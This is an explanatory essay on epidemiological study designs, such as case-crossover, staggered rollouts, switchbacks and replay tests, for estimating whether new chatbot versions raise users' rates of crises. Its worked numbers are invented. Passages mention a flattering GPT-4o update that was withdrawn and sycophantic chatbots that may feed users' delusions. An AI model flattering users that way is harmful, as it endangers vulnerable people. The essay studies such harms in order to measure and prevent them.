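*Control for seasonal variation and time trend in case-crossover studies* (Bateson and Schwartz, 1999) reports simulations in which control days on both sides of the event controlled for trends best when they were close to it. But using a control window after the event requires the same assumption as the case series, that the incident does not affect later exposure. If half of the people who would have had the new version a week after their crisis go back to the old one because of the crisis, the combined ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.76.

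A time-stratified study divides the calendar into fixed blocks and draws each incident's comparison days from its own block. *Brevetoxins and emergency department visits among children*, a study of toxic algae in Florida, compared each visit with the same weekday in the same month and year. Under this rule, a crisis on Wednesday 16 April 2025 would be compared with 2, 9, 23 and 30 April. The rule removes the effects of seasons and slow trends. It also avoids a slight bias that arises in the usual analysis when comparison days move with each incident. The Florida study could safely use days after the visit because a child's trip to hospital does not change the amount of toxin in the air. Later days are less safe to use for chatbot users, because a trip to hospital may well change which model they open next.

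### When the new version is gaining users

In the invented study, 48 people used the new version only in the window just before their crisis, and 30 used it only in the earlier comparison window. If more people were adopting the new version over that period, people would have been more likely to use it in the later window even if it was harmless.

The case-time-control design measures this trend in people who had no incident. The analyst matches each case to such a person, gives that person the case's incident date, and looks up the same two windows. Suppose 39 of these controls used the new version only in the later window and 30 only in the earlier one. The trend alone then accounts for a ratio of 39 ÷ 30 = 1.3, and the corrected estimate is

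1.6 ÷ 1.3 = 1.23

The interval widens from 1.01–2.52 to 0.64–2.38 because the estimate of the trend is uncertain too. A company can easily supply more controls from its logs. Using ten times as many controls, with the same ratio, would narrow the interval to 0.76–1.99, which still includes 1, meaning no effect.

Controls bring back the comparison between different people that self-controlled designs are meant to avoid. *The case-time-control design* (1998) stresses that the correction is valid only under a specific model, which mainly requires that exposure would have followed the same trend in the people who had incidents as in the controls. People prone to crises might be heavier users who try new models sooner. If their own trend was 1.5 rather than 1.3, the correct estimate is 1.07.

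Matching can reduce this difference. *Evaluation of the risk of cardiovascular events with clarithromycin* matched its controls on sex, age, general practice and registration period. A chatbot study could match users on country, subscription, joining date and how quickly they adopted earlier models.

Another solution is to use future cases as controls. *Gabapentinoids and Risk of Hip Fracture*, a study of drugs for nerve pain and epilepsy, ran one case-crossover analysis on patients with a fracture and another on patients who would have one later. Someone who has a crisis in May could serve as a control for someone who has one in April. Future cases probably resemble present ones more than other users do, but they must not yet be affected by the harm under study. If delusions take months to build up, the person with a crisis in May might already be unwell in April and choosing models accordingly.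 The most recent cases also have no future cases to compare with.

These corrections can change a conclusion. Dong, Wang and colleagues studied a group of diabetes drugs and hospital admissions for heart failure in *Comparison of Different Case Crossover Variants in Handling Exposure Time Trend*. The plain case-crossover ratio was 1.52. Correcting with two sets of outside controls reduced it to 0.90 and 0.96, and correcting with future cases reduced it to 0.92. The corrected intervals were wide (0.39 to 2.21 with future cases), so the study did not show that the drugs were safe.

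### People who switch and do not go back

A related error arises when people keep using whatever they start. Anyone who moves permanently to the new version between the two windows is counted as using it only in the window before the incident. If, among people who switch back and forth, 30 used the new version only in that window and 30 only in the earlier one, and another 18 people moved to it for good, the result is again 48 against 30, even though the new version is harmless.

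*Persistent User Bias in Case-Crossover Studies in Pharmacoepidemiology* (2016) measured this bias in Danish records by pairing long-term medicines with conditions the medicines were assumed not to cause. Statins, which lower cholesterol, appeared to raise the risk of a detached retina by 60 per cent. The ratio was similar in people without a detached retina, so using them as a control group removed the error. For wrist fractures and strokes, ratios stayed above 1 even after this correction. One possible reason is that people whose health is getting worse start more medicines.

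Published case-crossover studies of medical products often fail the design's basic requirements. Gault and colleagues found that 18 of 53 did, mostly because patients took the drug continuously. Of the 35 that passed, 22 left it unclear whether use of the drug was rising or falling. A chatbot study could limit the problem by including only people who had already switched back and forth between versions before either window began.

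### Where one person's version varies

A case-crossover design cannot estimate a new version's effect when a company moves everyone to it permanently on one day. People who have a crisis in the first week all have the new version just before it and the old version in the comparison window, so the ratio is infinite whether or not the new version is harmful. Adding controls does not help, because they all switched too. People who have a crisis later have the new version in both windows, so they drop out of the analysis.

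Time-stratified windows work slightly better for a short-lived update such as HH. HH was serving users on Saturday 26 April 2025 but not on the three earlier Saturdays of that month. If there were 12 crises on that day and an average of 8 on the other three Saturdays, the ratio would be 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. As in the case series, though, the daily totals would give the same ratio.

The design is more useful when the same person moves between versions at different times from other people. This can happen in several ways.

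| Reason for the change of version | What it depends on | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Router that reacts to distress | The conversation | The crisis causes the exposure |
| Router that balances load between servers | Total demand | Busy hours differ from quiet ones |
| Fallback to a smaller model at a usage limit | The person's recent use | Long sessions may cause the harm themselves |
| Choice of model from a menu | The person | State of mind affects the choice |
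| Use of several companies' assistants in a week | The person | No single company has the full record |

Routing for technical reasons is the most promising of these, because it has little to do with any one user's state of mind. The analyst would still have to match the windows by hour, because demand varies by time of day. The bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to differently configured servers in August 2025 would have provided such variation if the log recorded each diversion. Random switching by the company would be even better.

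### Choosing a model because a crisis has begun

A person who is becoming manic may look for a model that seems warmer or will keep talking through the night. Suppose 40 people switch from the old model to the new one for ordinary reasons, 40 switch the other way, and early symptoms lead another 20 to pick the new model just before their crisis. The ratio is then 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 even if the new model is harmless. A control group would not reveal this error, because people without a crisis have no early symptoms. Iannelli and Ai found a similar problem over half an hour in their browsing study, where people's existing activity accounted for most of an apparent effect of chatbot replies.

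The simulations by Takeuchi and colleagues suggest how large such errors can get. In one, a temporary condition made people five times as likely to start a harmless drug and five times as likely to have an incident. The case-crossover estimate averaged 1.11, and the case-series estimate averaged 1.09. In another simulation, half of the patients had a fixed vulnerability that made the temporary condition five times as dangerous, and the estimates rose to 1.45 and 1.43. Comparing people with themselves removes the constant effect of a vulnerability, but not its effect on how dangerous a temporary condition is. Bipolar disorder, for example, could increase the risk from sleepless nights in this way.

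Moving the hazard window back to the days before the first recorded symptom would reduce the bias, because anyone who changed models after becoming unwell would count under the model they used while still well. This works only if the recorded date of the first symptom is reliable, and families often recognise early signs of mania only in hindsight. Asking people why they changed models has a similar weakness, because what they have read about the model since then may affect their explanation.

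### The effect of one version and the effect of any chatbot

If people talk to chatbots more in the days before a crisis, they will use every version more in the hazard window. Comparing use of the new version with no use would mix the version's own effect with the effect of using any chatbot and with the reasons for using one.

The antibiotic study described by Bots and colleagues had this difficulty, because people take antibiotics when they have an infection, and the infection itself might harm them. The investigators divided the ratio for the antibiotics under suspicion by the ratio for other antibiotics. Epidemiologists call the second group of drugs an active comparator. The older version can play that part for a chatbot. Consider people who used the chatbot in only one of the two windows:

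| Version used | Before the crisis only | Comparison window only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Old | 45 | 30 | 1.5 |

The new version's relative incidence compared with the old one is 2.0 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.52. This comparison removes the effect of a sleepless week only if sleepless people turn to both versions equally. It also doesn't explain the old version's ratio of 1.5. The old version may also be harmful, or people may talk to it more when they are already unwell.

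The comparison is more direct for people who used the chatbot in both windows but with different versions, like the 78 in the first example. They may still have talked for much longer just before the crisis than in the other window, so the log should include hours of use.

Detecting a difference in risk between two versions takes many more cases than showing that the product as a whole affects risk. In the mobile phone study, the ratio was 5.9 for hands-free phones and 3.9 for hand-held ones, both clearly above 1. The difference between them was not statistically significant, even with 170 drivers who had used a phone just before their collision.

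### Case-crossover and case series results from the same data

Takeuchi and colleagues also applied both designs to a Tokyo hospital's records to test whether macrolides, a family of antibiotics, cause liver injury.

| Length of risk period | Case-crossover | Case series |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 4.38 (2.81 to 6.82) | 3.54 (3.05 to 4.11) |
| 30 days | 3.88 (2.65 to 5.69) | 2.65 (2.33 to 3.00) |
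| 45 days | 3.23 (2.30 to 4.53) | 2.23 (1.99 to 2.51) |

Both designs point to harm. The case series is much more precise because it uses each patient's whole observation period. For the 15-day period, 942 patients contributed to the case series and only 129 to the case-crossover analysis. The true ratio is unknown, so the table cannot show which design's estimate is closer to it.

The simulations can, because the true ratio in them was 3.

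| Problem in the data | Case-crossover | Case series |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and incidents both rising | 3.07 | 3.79 |
| No data on people whose incident came before their first exposure | 3.02 | 5.03 |
| Risk period set at 5 days when the effect lasts 15 | 0.99 | 2.89 |
| Risk period set at 25 days | 2.21 | 2.19 |

The case-crossover result in the first row is less reassuring for chatbots than it looks, because exposure in that simulation grew by only 0.1 per cent a day, or about 1.5 per cent from one 15-day window to the next. In the router example, a version's share rose from 30 to 40 per cent in a week, which produced a false ratio of 1.56. The case series in the first row had no calendar terms, which would have corrected at least part of its error.

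The second row matters most if a company deletes the records of people who close their accounts after a crisis. The case-crossover estimate stays unbiased in the simulation because the people with missing records had not yet used the drug in either window. In a chatbot study, some of the people whose records were deleted might have tried the new version in the comparison window, and losing them would bias this design too.

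Once a company has linked version logs to medical records, it can run both the case-crossover and case series designs on the same cases with little extra work. If only the case-crossover estimate is raised, growing use of the new version is a likely reason. If only the case series estimate is raised, the analyst should check whether people are leaving the service after a crisis. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence when users choose their own models, because early symptoms can raise both by about the same amount.

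## Staggered rollouts, random timing and reversals

When everyone changes version on the same day, neither the case series nor the case-crossover design can separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date. A company can avoid this problem by giving the new version to some users earlier than others. The users still on the old version then show what else was changing.

### Two groups and two fortnights

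Suppose a company divides its users into two equal groups, A and B. Both groups have the old version for the first two weeks, and only group A has the new version for the next two.

| Group | Incidents, first fortnight | Incidents, second fortnight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (old version) | 84 (new version) | 2.1 |
| B | 40 (old version) | 56 (old version) | 1.4 |

A's incidents rose 2.1-fold with the new version, while B's rose by 40 per cent without it. If the same outside cause affected both groups equally, A would have had 56 incidents without the new version, so the relative incidence is 2.1 ÷ 1.4 = 1.5, rather than the 2.1 that comparing A only with itself suggests. A case series with a term for the second fortnight would give the same answer from the 220 incidents alone, without data on unaffected users.

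Dividing one ratio by the other works only if A and B would have followed the same trend. This assumption is much safer if a lottery decides which group goes first, and the analyst can then also compare 84 with 56 directly. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that when the timing is random, the weight given to the groups' earlier difference affects an estimate's precision but not whether it is right on average. Here the 95 per cent interval is 1.07 to 2.10 for the direct comparison and 0.86 to 2.61 for the ratio of ratios. Large random groups differ in the first fortnight only by chance, so dividing by those counts adds noise. The earlier counts would be more useful if the groups were a few regions with lasting differences. The analyst should choose the weight, or a rule for estimating it, before seeing the results.

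Random timing doesn't protect against mistakes in the analysis. Roth and Sant'Anna re-examined a training programme that Chicago had given to its police officers in random order. The original study had reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but a statistical error had inflated the estimates. The corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints, though it could not exclude a fall of up to 33 per cent. With better weights, the same data excluded any fall of more than 13 per cent.

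### Four ways to schedule a release

| Design | What the company does | Carry-over | Users influencing one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollout order | Draws lots for each account's release date | Effects of the old version must fade soon after the switch | Early users must not affect those still waiting |
| Stepped release | Switches whole groups in random order until everyone has the new version | The same | Influence must stay within each group |
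| Held-back group | Keeps a random group on the old version | The same for everyone else | Users of the new version must not affect the held-back group |
| Switchback | Alternates the versions for everyone at once, in random order | Effects of both versions must end within a known time | Allowed, because everyone has the same version |

Influence between users can hide harm. Suppose group B would have had 50 incidents in the second fortnight, but its members read posts by people in group A and adopted some of their delusions, which added six more. The observed ratio is 84 ÷ 56 = 1.5, but without this influence it would have been 84 ÷ 50 = 1.68. Switching whole towns or schools together would keep more of the influence inside each group, but would leave fewer groups to compare.

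The three designs that compare groups also assume that people do not react to a version before they get it. Roth and Sant'Anna call this the absence of anticipation. A user who hears about the new version might violate this assumption by opening a second account to try it or putting off some tasks until it arrives.

Medical researchers call a stepped release in random order a stepped wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes it as particularly relevant when researchers expect a treatment to do more good than harm, or when they can't deliver it to all participants at once. If four groups of chatbot users switch to a new version at the start of weeks 2, 3, 4 and 5, both versions are in use during weeks 2 to 4. Comparing groups within one of those weeks keeps the benefit of randomization, but comparing a group with its own earlier weeks can mix up the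 effect of the new version with other changes over time. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) notes that most analyses combine the two kinds of comparison. It recommends presenting the within-period results separately and relying little on data from long before or after the rollout.

If a harm takes two weeks to appear, the company can make each step longer than two weeks, or the analyst can leave out each group's first two weeks on the new version. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) finds that increasing the share of people treated at a steady rate gives nearly the most precise estimates. Software companies often use a different schedule. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing a changed prompt to 5–10 per cent of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and rolling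 back if quality drops. That can catch a fault that appears at once, but it leaves little time to compare incidents before everyone has the new version.

To test whether chance could explain the result of a random rollout, an analyst can recalculate the result for every order the randomization could have produced. This requires many units. Change.org gave its AI writing tool to three countries before Australia. Even if it had chosen the last country at random, only four outcomes would have been possible, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.25. Randomizing individual accounts avoids this limit.

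The analysis should go by the version each person was due to receive, even if they used another. Corpus and colleagues measured the effect of access to the writing tool, not of its use, because they could not reliably tell when people had used it. They estimated that AI had generated over half of the petitions written with access. If only half of group A's use went to a version that doubled the rate, the estimated rate ratio would be 1.5. This is correct for the effect of offering the version but understates the effect of using it. Comparing only people who chose to use the version would bring back differences between people.

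A held-back group, which stays on the old version for months, can reveal slow effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experiments at 13 surveyed organisations last two weeks or less. At a workshop with staff from 15 online platforms, participants largely agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run ones, though changes to signals of content quality were among the exceptions. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality protections, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. This experiment measured activity rather than harm, but a flattering chatbot could follow the same pattern, with users enthusiastic at first and harmed later.

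If the company holds back one group of users for so long that the rest receive three further updates, the difference between the two groups reflects all of the updates together. To judge each version separately, the company needs a new held-back group at each release.

Connections between users can shrink the measured difference between those who have a feature and those who don't. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work only when both people in a connection have them. If the company holds back a fifth of its users, someone with the feature still lacks it in about a fifth of their connections, so the measured effect is about a fifth too small. The analyst can correct this by dividing the measured effect by the share of connections that changed. For chatbots, the problem would mainly affect group chats and shared workspaces.

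**Switchbacks.** In early switchback experiments, researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk. Online marketplaces now use the design because their customers and workers affect one another. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company with a new pricing rule. If only some drivers get the rule, their behavior changes what the others earn, so the company alternates the whole city between the old rule and the new one.

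Carry-over is the main weakness of alternating between versions. Suppose a company switches between two chatbot versions weekly, and the new one doubles the rate of incidents, but the increase starts two days after each switch to the new version and ends two days after each switch back. Relative to the normal rate, weeks on the new version average (2 × 1 + 5 × 2) ÷ 7 = 1.71, and weeks on the old one average (2 × 2 + 5 × 1) ÷ 7 = 1.29, so the estimated ratio is 1.33. Excluding the first two days after every switch (a burn-in period) recovers the true ratio of 2.

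Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, studied effects that fade gradually but never quite end. Halving the error of a standard switchback takes an experiment about eight times as long without burn-in periods, but little more than four times as long with them. Their model excludes effects that accumulate or persist, such as a delusion that grows over months or a false belief stored in a chatbot's memory.

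*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) stresses that switchbacks also produce fewer independent comparisons than you would expect from the amount of data. If a company assigns each of two versions to four of eight weeks, there are 70 possible orders, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.014, however many people use the product. With two weeks of each version, there are six possible orders and the smallest possible p-value is 0.17.

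*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against the design when carry-over is large, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. A companion chatbot whose personality changed every week would meet at least the first two conditions. The design suits a harm that starts and ends quickly, such as a coding agent deleting files. A company could also randomly assign each user a version separately every week. This would give far more assignments and the random switching a case-crossover study needs, but users could again influence one another.

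### When the first users differ from the rest

Companies rarely choose the first users at random. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before a launch. Companies also commonly start with paying customers or a few small countries. Public health programmes choose people by need. *A Case-Based Monitoring Approach to Evaluate Safety of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Ab Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2022) describes Malaysia's COVID-19 vaccination campaign, in which health workers came first, then older and high-risk people, then other adults.

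A lasting difference in risk between the groups has little effect on the ratio of ratios. If group A is made up of paying users who have half the usual risk, its incidents rise from 20 to 42 while B's rise from 40 to 56, and the ratio of ratios is still 1.5. Comparing only the second fortnight's counts, 42 and 56, would make the harmful version look protective.

A difference in trend causes more bias. Volunteers may be enthusiasts whose hours of use are growing quickly. If their incidents would have risen by 80 per cent without the new version, while B's rose by 40 per cent, the true relative incidence is 2.1 ÷ 1.8 = 1.17. People may also volunteer because the current version has been upsetting them. Their incident rate might then have fallen anyway, which would make the new version look safer than it is.

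A correct result for the first group to receive a version may not apply to everyone else. Suppose the version raises the rate of incidents by 10 per cent among adults who pay for a work account and doubles it among isolated teenagers. If only the adults receive it at first, researchers will find little harm until the full release. Starting in a low-risk region has the same drawback and also yields fewer incidents to study.

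A company can let people sign up for a version and then draw lots to decide who starts this month and who starts next month. The comparison is fair among volunteers, though it doesn't show what will happen to other people. Without a lottery, comparing early users with later ones can be better than comparing them with people who never get the version. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of American social security offices in which local conditions predicted which offices closed but not when.

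### What a rollback adds

A rollback adds a second change in the opposite direction. If incidents rise at the release and fall at the rollback, any other explanation must account for both. The period after the rollback also helps remove a steady trend. Suppose the underlying rate grows by 20 per cent a month and a new version, in use for one month, raises it by 50 per cent. The monthly counts are 100, 180 and 144. The middle month is 1.8 times the first and 1.25 times the last, and the geometric mean of those ratios is √(1.8 × 1.25) = 1.5, which is the new version's effect without the trend.

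However, the date of a rollback usually depends on the incident count. Companies roll back when incidents look high, and a more ordinary week is likely to follow an unusually bad one even if nobody acts (regression to the mean). Suppose a product averages 50 incidents a week, with only random variation, and the company rolls back whenever a week has 65 or more. The chance of at least one such week in a year is about 70 per cent. Those weeks average 67 or 68 incidents and the weeks after them average 50, so a rollback that had no effect would appear to cut incidents by about 26 per cent.

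Measures of model behavior also fluctuate within a single release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The median variation was greater within one model's time in service than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. System prompt updates may account for some of this within-model variation. A rollback triggered by a week's peak could therefore come shortly before the rate would have fallen anyway.

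Fading news coverage can produce the same drop in reports. Suppose 500 incidents happen every week and people normally report 10 per cent of them. A scandal raises the share to 20 per cent in the week of the rollback, and three weeks later it has fallen to 12 per cent. Weekly reports fall from 100 to 60 even though the number of incidents has not changed.

An analyst can reduce these errors by comparing the weeks after the rollback with the weeks before the release, leaving out the peak that prompted the decision. Using an outcome other than the one that triggered the rollback also helps. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because of its replies, not because of a count of psychiatric crises, so regression to the mean would be less of a concern in hospital data on such crises. News coverage could still have affected what doctors recorded. Rolling back groups of users in random order would give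 the best comparison, but it would leave some of them on a suspect version for longer.

### How many user-weeks a rare harm needs

All these designs need enough incidents. Bosomprah (2013), in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, gives a standard formula for the observation time required in each of two equal groups. If λ₀ is the incident rate under the old version and λ₁ the rate under the new one, it is

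(1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₀)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a harm that rises from 1 to 2 per 100,000 user-weeks, the result is

7.84 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001² = 2.35 million user-weeks

An alternative formula in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, which uses the logarithms of the rates, gives 2.45 million. A reasonable target is therefore about 2.4 million user-weeks in each group, though detecting a smaller increase would require far more.

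| True relative incidence | User-weeks in each group | Expected incidents in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 million | 31 |
| 2 | 2.4 million | 71 |
| 1.5 | 7.8 million | 196 |
| 1.2 | 43 million | 950 |

An A/B test with 10,000 users in each group for two weeks provides only 20,000 user-weeks per group. If the old version's rate is 1 incident per 100,000 user-weeks and the new version doubles it, the expected number of incidents is 0.2 in the old version's group and 0.4 in the new version's, and there is a 55 per cent chance of seeing none in either group. Even if the new version's group has no incidents, its true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 100,000 user-weeks, 15 times the old rate.

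Even fairly large tests can be too small to detect a doubling. An experiment at Microsoft described in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) had about 300,000 users in each group for less than a month, or roughly half of the 2.4 million user-weeks needed. A seven-week test at WeChat described in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) had about 666,000 users in each group, or 4.7 million user-weeks, which would be enough. But it was one of only two long tests of a single change that WeChat's search team ran in the period studied, because such tests are expensive.

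Finding enough users is less of a problem for the largest chatbots. With 500 million weekly users, a one-day release to 5 per cent of them provides about 3.6 million user-weeks. But if the company learns of only one in ten incidents, it needs about 24 million user-weeks. A one-day test will also miss any harm that takes a week to develop. OpenAI judged its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between replies, and usage patterns. These don't measure harm, so more users would only have made the tests more precise about other things.

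Vaccine makers met the same problem with intussusception, a bowel obstruction in infants. American regulators licensed the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in 1998, and its maker withdrew it the following year. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, earlier trials had hinted at the danger but were too small to establish it, and the risk was eventually estimated at one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. Merck therefore tested its own vaccine on about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains that the planners expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 children if the vaccine was safe, too few to rule out a doubling of the risk. The trial's final test was whether the data ruled out a more than tenfold increase.

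A full release produces many more incidents than a trial. If 100 million people use a product each week, a harm that occurs once per 100,000 user-weeks causes 1,000 incidents a week even under the old version. Ab Rahman and colleagues calculate that a self-controlled study needs about 69 cases to detect a doubling when half of the observation period is exposed. That is close to the 71 incidents in the table, but researchers need records for only those 69 people instead of following 4.7 million user-weeks. Sato, Kawazoe and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison design and evaluation power in cohort and self-controlled case series designs* that finding 100 cases of a harm that affects one person in 100,000 requires a population of 10 million.

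A case-only analysis therefore helps most when the harm is too rare for a trial, the release eventually reaches a very large population, and users switch on different dates. India introduced a rotavirus vaccine state by state from 2016, after trials of 6,799 to 7,500 infants could not settle whether it caused intussusception. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccine (Rotavac) in Indian infants* (Das, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reported a relative incidence of 1.48 (interval 0.67 to 3.02) in the three weeks after a dose. The researchers had planned for 220 cases but had only 52 in vaccinated children, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a tripling of the risk.

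### Keeping people on a version thought less safe

Holding back a new version that a company believes is safer exposes some users to avoidable harm, and giving anyone a version it suspects is worse seems wrong. Medical ethics addresses both objections through equipoise, or real uncertainty about which option is better. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that without equipoise, nobody can justify delaying a treatment mainly to measure its effect. They accept a stepped trial more readily when its main purpose is to deliver the treatment and a gradual introduction is unavoidable.

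Companies often have to release software gradually to protect their servers and catch bugs. Choosing the order by lottery then doesn't increase the number of people who wait, though it may change who they are. Supporters also say that a stepped release is fair because everyone eventually gets the new version, but that doesn't help a person who is harmed while waiting. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (Prost, Binik and colleagues, 2015) examines this fairness argument and two other common arguments through six case studies.

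A stronger reply is that companies are often unsure which version is safer. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update after encouraging tests and withdrew it days later. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* describes contextual equipoise, in which a treatment is known to work but there is doubt about whether a way of delivering it will work in a particular setting. Similarly, a safety filter that performs well on stored prompts may fail with distressed people in long conversations. When the old version has a clear and serious fault, such as giving out lethal doses as medical advice, there is no such doubt, and the company should fix it for everyone at once and accept weaker evidence about the effect.

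Testing a new version on some users first can cause far less harm than releasing it to everyone at once. Detecting a version that doubles a risk of 1 per 100,000 user-weeks takes 2.4 million user-weeks in the new version's group, which means about 24 additional incidents. Releasing that version to 100 million people at once would cause 1,000 additional incidents in the first week. If the new version instead halves the risk, the test needs 4.7 million user-weeks in each group, and the held-back users suffer about 24 incidents that the new version would have prevented. Users in the test take on these risks to protect everyone else, which is a good reason to tell them about it and let them leave.

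Rules for stopping early can limit the harm further. An independent board monitored Merck's trial and could recommend ending it as soon as the vaccinated group had significantly more cases than the placebo group. Heyse and colleagues estimated that a vaccine with six times the normal risk would almost certainly have triggered the rule, while a safe one had a 6 per cent chance of triggering it. A similar rule for two equal groups of chatbot users would stop the test if the first six incidents all occurred under the new version. Facebook kept a group of users on weaker protections for two years, which is harder to defend than a short test with such a rule, unless the company had good reason to think the effects would take that long to appear.

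The commercial objections are that running two versions costs more, customers resent waiting, and rivals may get ahead. Long tests can also be wasted effort. *SQR* (2018), a guide to experiments at LinkedIn, says that nobody learned anything from most long-term held-back groups there, and advises using them only to answer a clear question.

The group can be small, however. If nearly everyone else has the new version, detecting a doubling takes about 1.6 million user-weeks on the old one. For a product with 100 million weekly users, that means holding back 1.6 per cent of them for one week, provided the company can identify every incident. If a harm takes three months to appear, the company would have to keep the old version running for at least that long.

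## Separating the model from everything else that changed

A random rollout can show that a new version raised the rate of incidents without showing which part of it did so. One update may change several things that shape the replies, such as the weights, system prompt, filters, memory and routing. A new interface or price can change who uses the product and for how long without changing the replies. If the people who get the new version also get the new price, even a random rollout measures only the combined effect.

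### Bundled updates

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep replies short. Anyone comparing coding failures before and after that date would probably have blamed the new model for a rise. Anthropic separated the two changes by ablation, removing lines of the prompt and rerunning evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the instruction could hurt performance without the new model.

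According to InfoQ (2026), several weeks of internal testing missed the 3 per cent drop because the evaluations were too narrow to detect it and staff were using different builds from the public. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which showed Claude shifting from researching a problem first to editing code first. Such records can establish that a product's behavior changed, but tracing the change to one line of a prompt requires someone who can remove that line and keep everything else the same.

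Parts of an update can also interact. Anthropic found that the instruction hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. In this invented example, a company randomly assigns users to four combinations of weights and prompt and counts incidents per million user-weeks:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10 | 11 |
| New weights | 12 | 18 |

The new weights alone raise the rate by 20 per cent and the new prompt alone raises it by 10 per cent, but together they raise it by 80 per cent. With the new prompt in place, the new weights raise the rate by 64 per cent rather than 20, so no single figure describes how much of the rise they caused. The company can still decide what to do, because removing the new prompt would bring the rate down from 18 to 12 and restoring the old weights would bring it down to 11.

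### When "the effect of the version" is well defined

Many medical exposures come in several forms, and epidemiologists have worked out what an estimate means when a study combines them. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) calls such an exposure composite because each of its values can result from several more specific treatments. "GPT-4o in April 2025" is composite in this sense because the name covered GG, HH, and HH with a revised prompt.

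A causal estimate normally requires consistency, meaning that a person's outcome would be the same whichever form of the treatment they received. Without consistency, an analyst compares "different treatments under the same label" (*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*). *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that the forms can differ as long as the differences don't meaningfully change the effect. Two data centres running the same configuration would usually meet this condition, but HH and GG might not.

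If the differences do matter, the estimate is an average over the configurations in use. Suppose a chatbot keeps one name for a fortnight but runs configuration A for 11 days, with a relative incidence of 1.1, and configuration B for three days, with a relative incidence of 2.0. If use is constant, a study that treats the name as one model will estimate (11 × 1.1 + 3 × 2.0) ÷ 14 = 1.29. That is correct for the fortnight but of little use to the company for predicting the next one. If the chatbot then ran A for three days and B for 11, the estimate would be 1.81.

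The epidemiologists VanderWeele and Hernán explain when analysts can estimate the overall effect of a composite treatment and when they can compare one specific form of it with another. Comparing forms requires a record of which form each person received. For a chatbot, that record is the version log.

Some epidemiologists think the demand for well-specified treatments goes too far. Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is vague, because exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this would stop researchers from studying obesity as a cause at all, contrary to much successful practice. The dispute matters less for a model update, because a company can restore the whole previous configuration, so it is fairly precise to ask what would have happened if OpenAI had kept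 GG. Asking what harm sycophancy did is vaguer, because OpenAI could have reduced sycophancy with a new prompt or a new reward signal, and each might have had other effects.

### Replay tests

A replay test compares the old and new versions' replies to the same inputs. A change in what people write therefore can't explain a difference between the replies.

To study a release, the analyst samples users' messages from before and after it, each with the conversation that led up to it. Both versions then reply to both sets, and graders assess the replies without knowing the version or the date. The results fill four cells, shown here with invented rates of harmful replies per 100,000:

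| Source of the messages | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 20 | 30 |
| After the release | 32 | 48 |

In real use, the company would have seen the rate rise from 20 to 48, a factor of 2.4. The new version multiplies the rate by 1.5 (across either row), and the change in messages multiplies it by 1.6 (down either column). Together, these account for the whole increase, since 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4.

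An analyst cannot always separate the effect of the version from the effect of the messages. If the last cell were 64, the new version would raise the rate by half on the earlier messages and double it on the later ones. This could happen if the new version handled relationship problems badly and more people began to write about them. The analyst should then report both ratios, because the version's effect depends on the messages it receives.

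Each message needs several runs, because the replies vary at random. If a message draws a harmful reply one time in ten, a single run will miss the harm 90 per cent of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35 per cent of the time. The analyst also needs a large sample of messages. Distinguishing 20 from 30 harmful replies per 100,000 takes roughly 390,000 independent replies in each cell. Running 10,000 messages 39 times each would produce that many replies, but if only one message in 1,000 is risky, the result would rest on about ten risky messages.

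### Replays of GPT-5 conversations

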